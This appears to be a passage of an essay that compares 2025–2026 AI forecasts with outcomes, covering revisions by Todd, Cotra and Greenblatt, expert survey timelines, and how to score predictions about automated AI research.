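Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

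Some of the forecasts, including Todd's own, were far too low:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) at end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming) at end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
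| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

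Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to often choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth would last. It continued, and AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts by this standard because it had assumed that growth would stay fast.

However, scoring forecasts before they come due makes forecasters look too cautious. If revenue passes $100 billion in July, a forecast of $90 billion by December is already too low, but a forecast of $225 billion, Todd's median for the leading companies' revenue, can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it affects the closer cases.

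Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In a survey of predictions for 2025, respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

### Cotra's correction

In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that this forecast already seemed much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

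The best horizon in November was about 40 hours, at the top of her original range. That is 0.7 doublings above her January median and 1.3 doublings below 100 hours. Unless there is a large jump in December, her original forecast will have been closer than her revised one. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year, and the 40-hour estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. But it shows how a forecaster can correctly notice that a forecast is too low, then raise it too far because of one impressive model.

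Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In January, other forecasters told her this seemed a little high. In the later post, she said she thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she could no longer see a solid trend that ruled out 2026. If the year ends without full automation, that will be only weak evidence that 10% was too high.

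### Why experts still say 2050

Surveyed experts give much later dates than the AI 2027 team does. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

These answers are earlier than ordinary medians because they assume that the milestone arrives this century. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of that gives the date by which they see a 40% chance of arrival, rather than the 50% chance that defines an ordinary median.

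The Institute's 2050 median is better compared with forecasts for TED-AI than with Lifland's January 2030 forecast for an Automated Coder, which is a much narrower milestone. TED-AI requires more skill than the Institute's milestone, since it must beat top experts, but it only has to cover "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The Institute's milestone requires AI to master every occupation on the list, so one difficult occupation could delay it for years. When the Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, Kokotajlo's TED-AI median was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033. Even with these more similar milestones, Lifland's forecast is about 17 years earlier than the median expert's.

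How much of the disagreement comes from definitions therefore depends on what happens after AI automates its own research. The AI 2027 team expects TED-AI to follow SAR fairly quickly, so switching milestones moves the date by a year or two and leaves most of the gap unexplained. Someone who shares the doubts Tadepalli describes could expect SAR in 2028 and still answer 2050 to the Institute's question. The survey doesn't show how many experts think this way.

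Experts and superforecasters have done poorly on recent questions, which is a reason to give less weight to the distant dates they forecast, but not to dismiss them. Someone can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be right that lawyers' or managers' work will be hard to automate.

### Making a vague prediction checkable

In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields. People could argue for years about whether this had come true. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

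He began with what such an AI would have to be able to do:

- fully or almost fully automate AI research and development;
- do almost all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the prediction as failed if AI clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed about 50%. His own probability was about 6%.

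With both probabilities stated, readers can calculate how much evidence each outcome would provide. If the prediction fails, the odds that Greenblatt's view is the better one rise by a factor of 0.94/0.5, or 1.9, so a failure alone would be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, as Greenblatt acknowledged. If it comes true, the odds shift towards Anthropic's view by a factor of 0.5/0.06, or 8.3, which would be strong evidence for Anthropic's judgement.

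He also wanted signs that people could check earlier. Since Anthropic had published almost none, he took the AI 2027 timeline, compressed it to 60% of its length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
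| December 2026 | Not needed | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | All AI research and development |

To compare this with METR's results, Greenblatt suggested halving the 50% horizon, because work inside a company is harder than METR's tasks. That reduces the November 2026 horizon from 40 hours to 20, well short of the two weeks that the timeline required in June. On this measure, Anthropic's prediction is at least five months behind.

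It looks better on speed-up. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for the second quarter is close to the figure for June. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, Cotra's range of 4 to 10 times for October includes the figure for September. People who look at different columns of the table could reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

Greenblatt's own expectations were too low. He had thought AI might, by early 2027, double the speed of research engineering and usually complete a day's work inside a company. By his conversion, AI could do more than that by November 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

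A prediction can also be easy to check but uninformative. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this had not come true on time, but he objected more to using the share of code as a measure. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, yet employees reported working only 20–40% faster. Even if AI wrote all the code, that would not show how close it was to doing research.

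### What a good benchmark record leaves open

A correct prediction favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose a forecaster who expects automated research soon gave this year's benchmark results a 70% chance, and one who expects it decades from now gave them 50%. Those results multiply the odds of the first view against the second by 1.4. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now give the first a 58% chance.

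In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But forecasters with late dates often expect rapid progress on benchmarks too, and some may expect a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real capability. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, so higher scores can't settle an argument between them.

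Progress in mathematics is some evidence against Mechanize's side of that argument. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas, but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. However, mathematicians and computers can check a proof, whereas it may take months of experiments to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

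A forecaster's good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. The miss about China in mid-2026 fits this pattern. From 2027 onwards, AI 2027 depends much more on what governments do.

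AI 2027's most important prediction, and the most relevant to automated research, is how much AI speeds up its own development. In the August grading, this measure was far behind most of the others. By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic had put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Little of that shift can reflect real change over three months. Most of it came from replacing one uncertain estimate with another, which makes this prediction one of the hardest to score.
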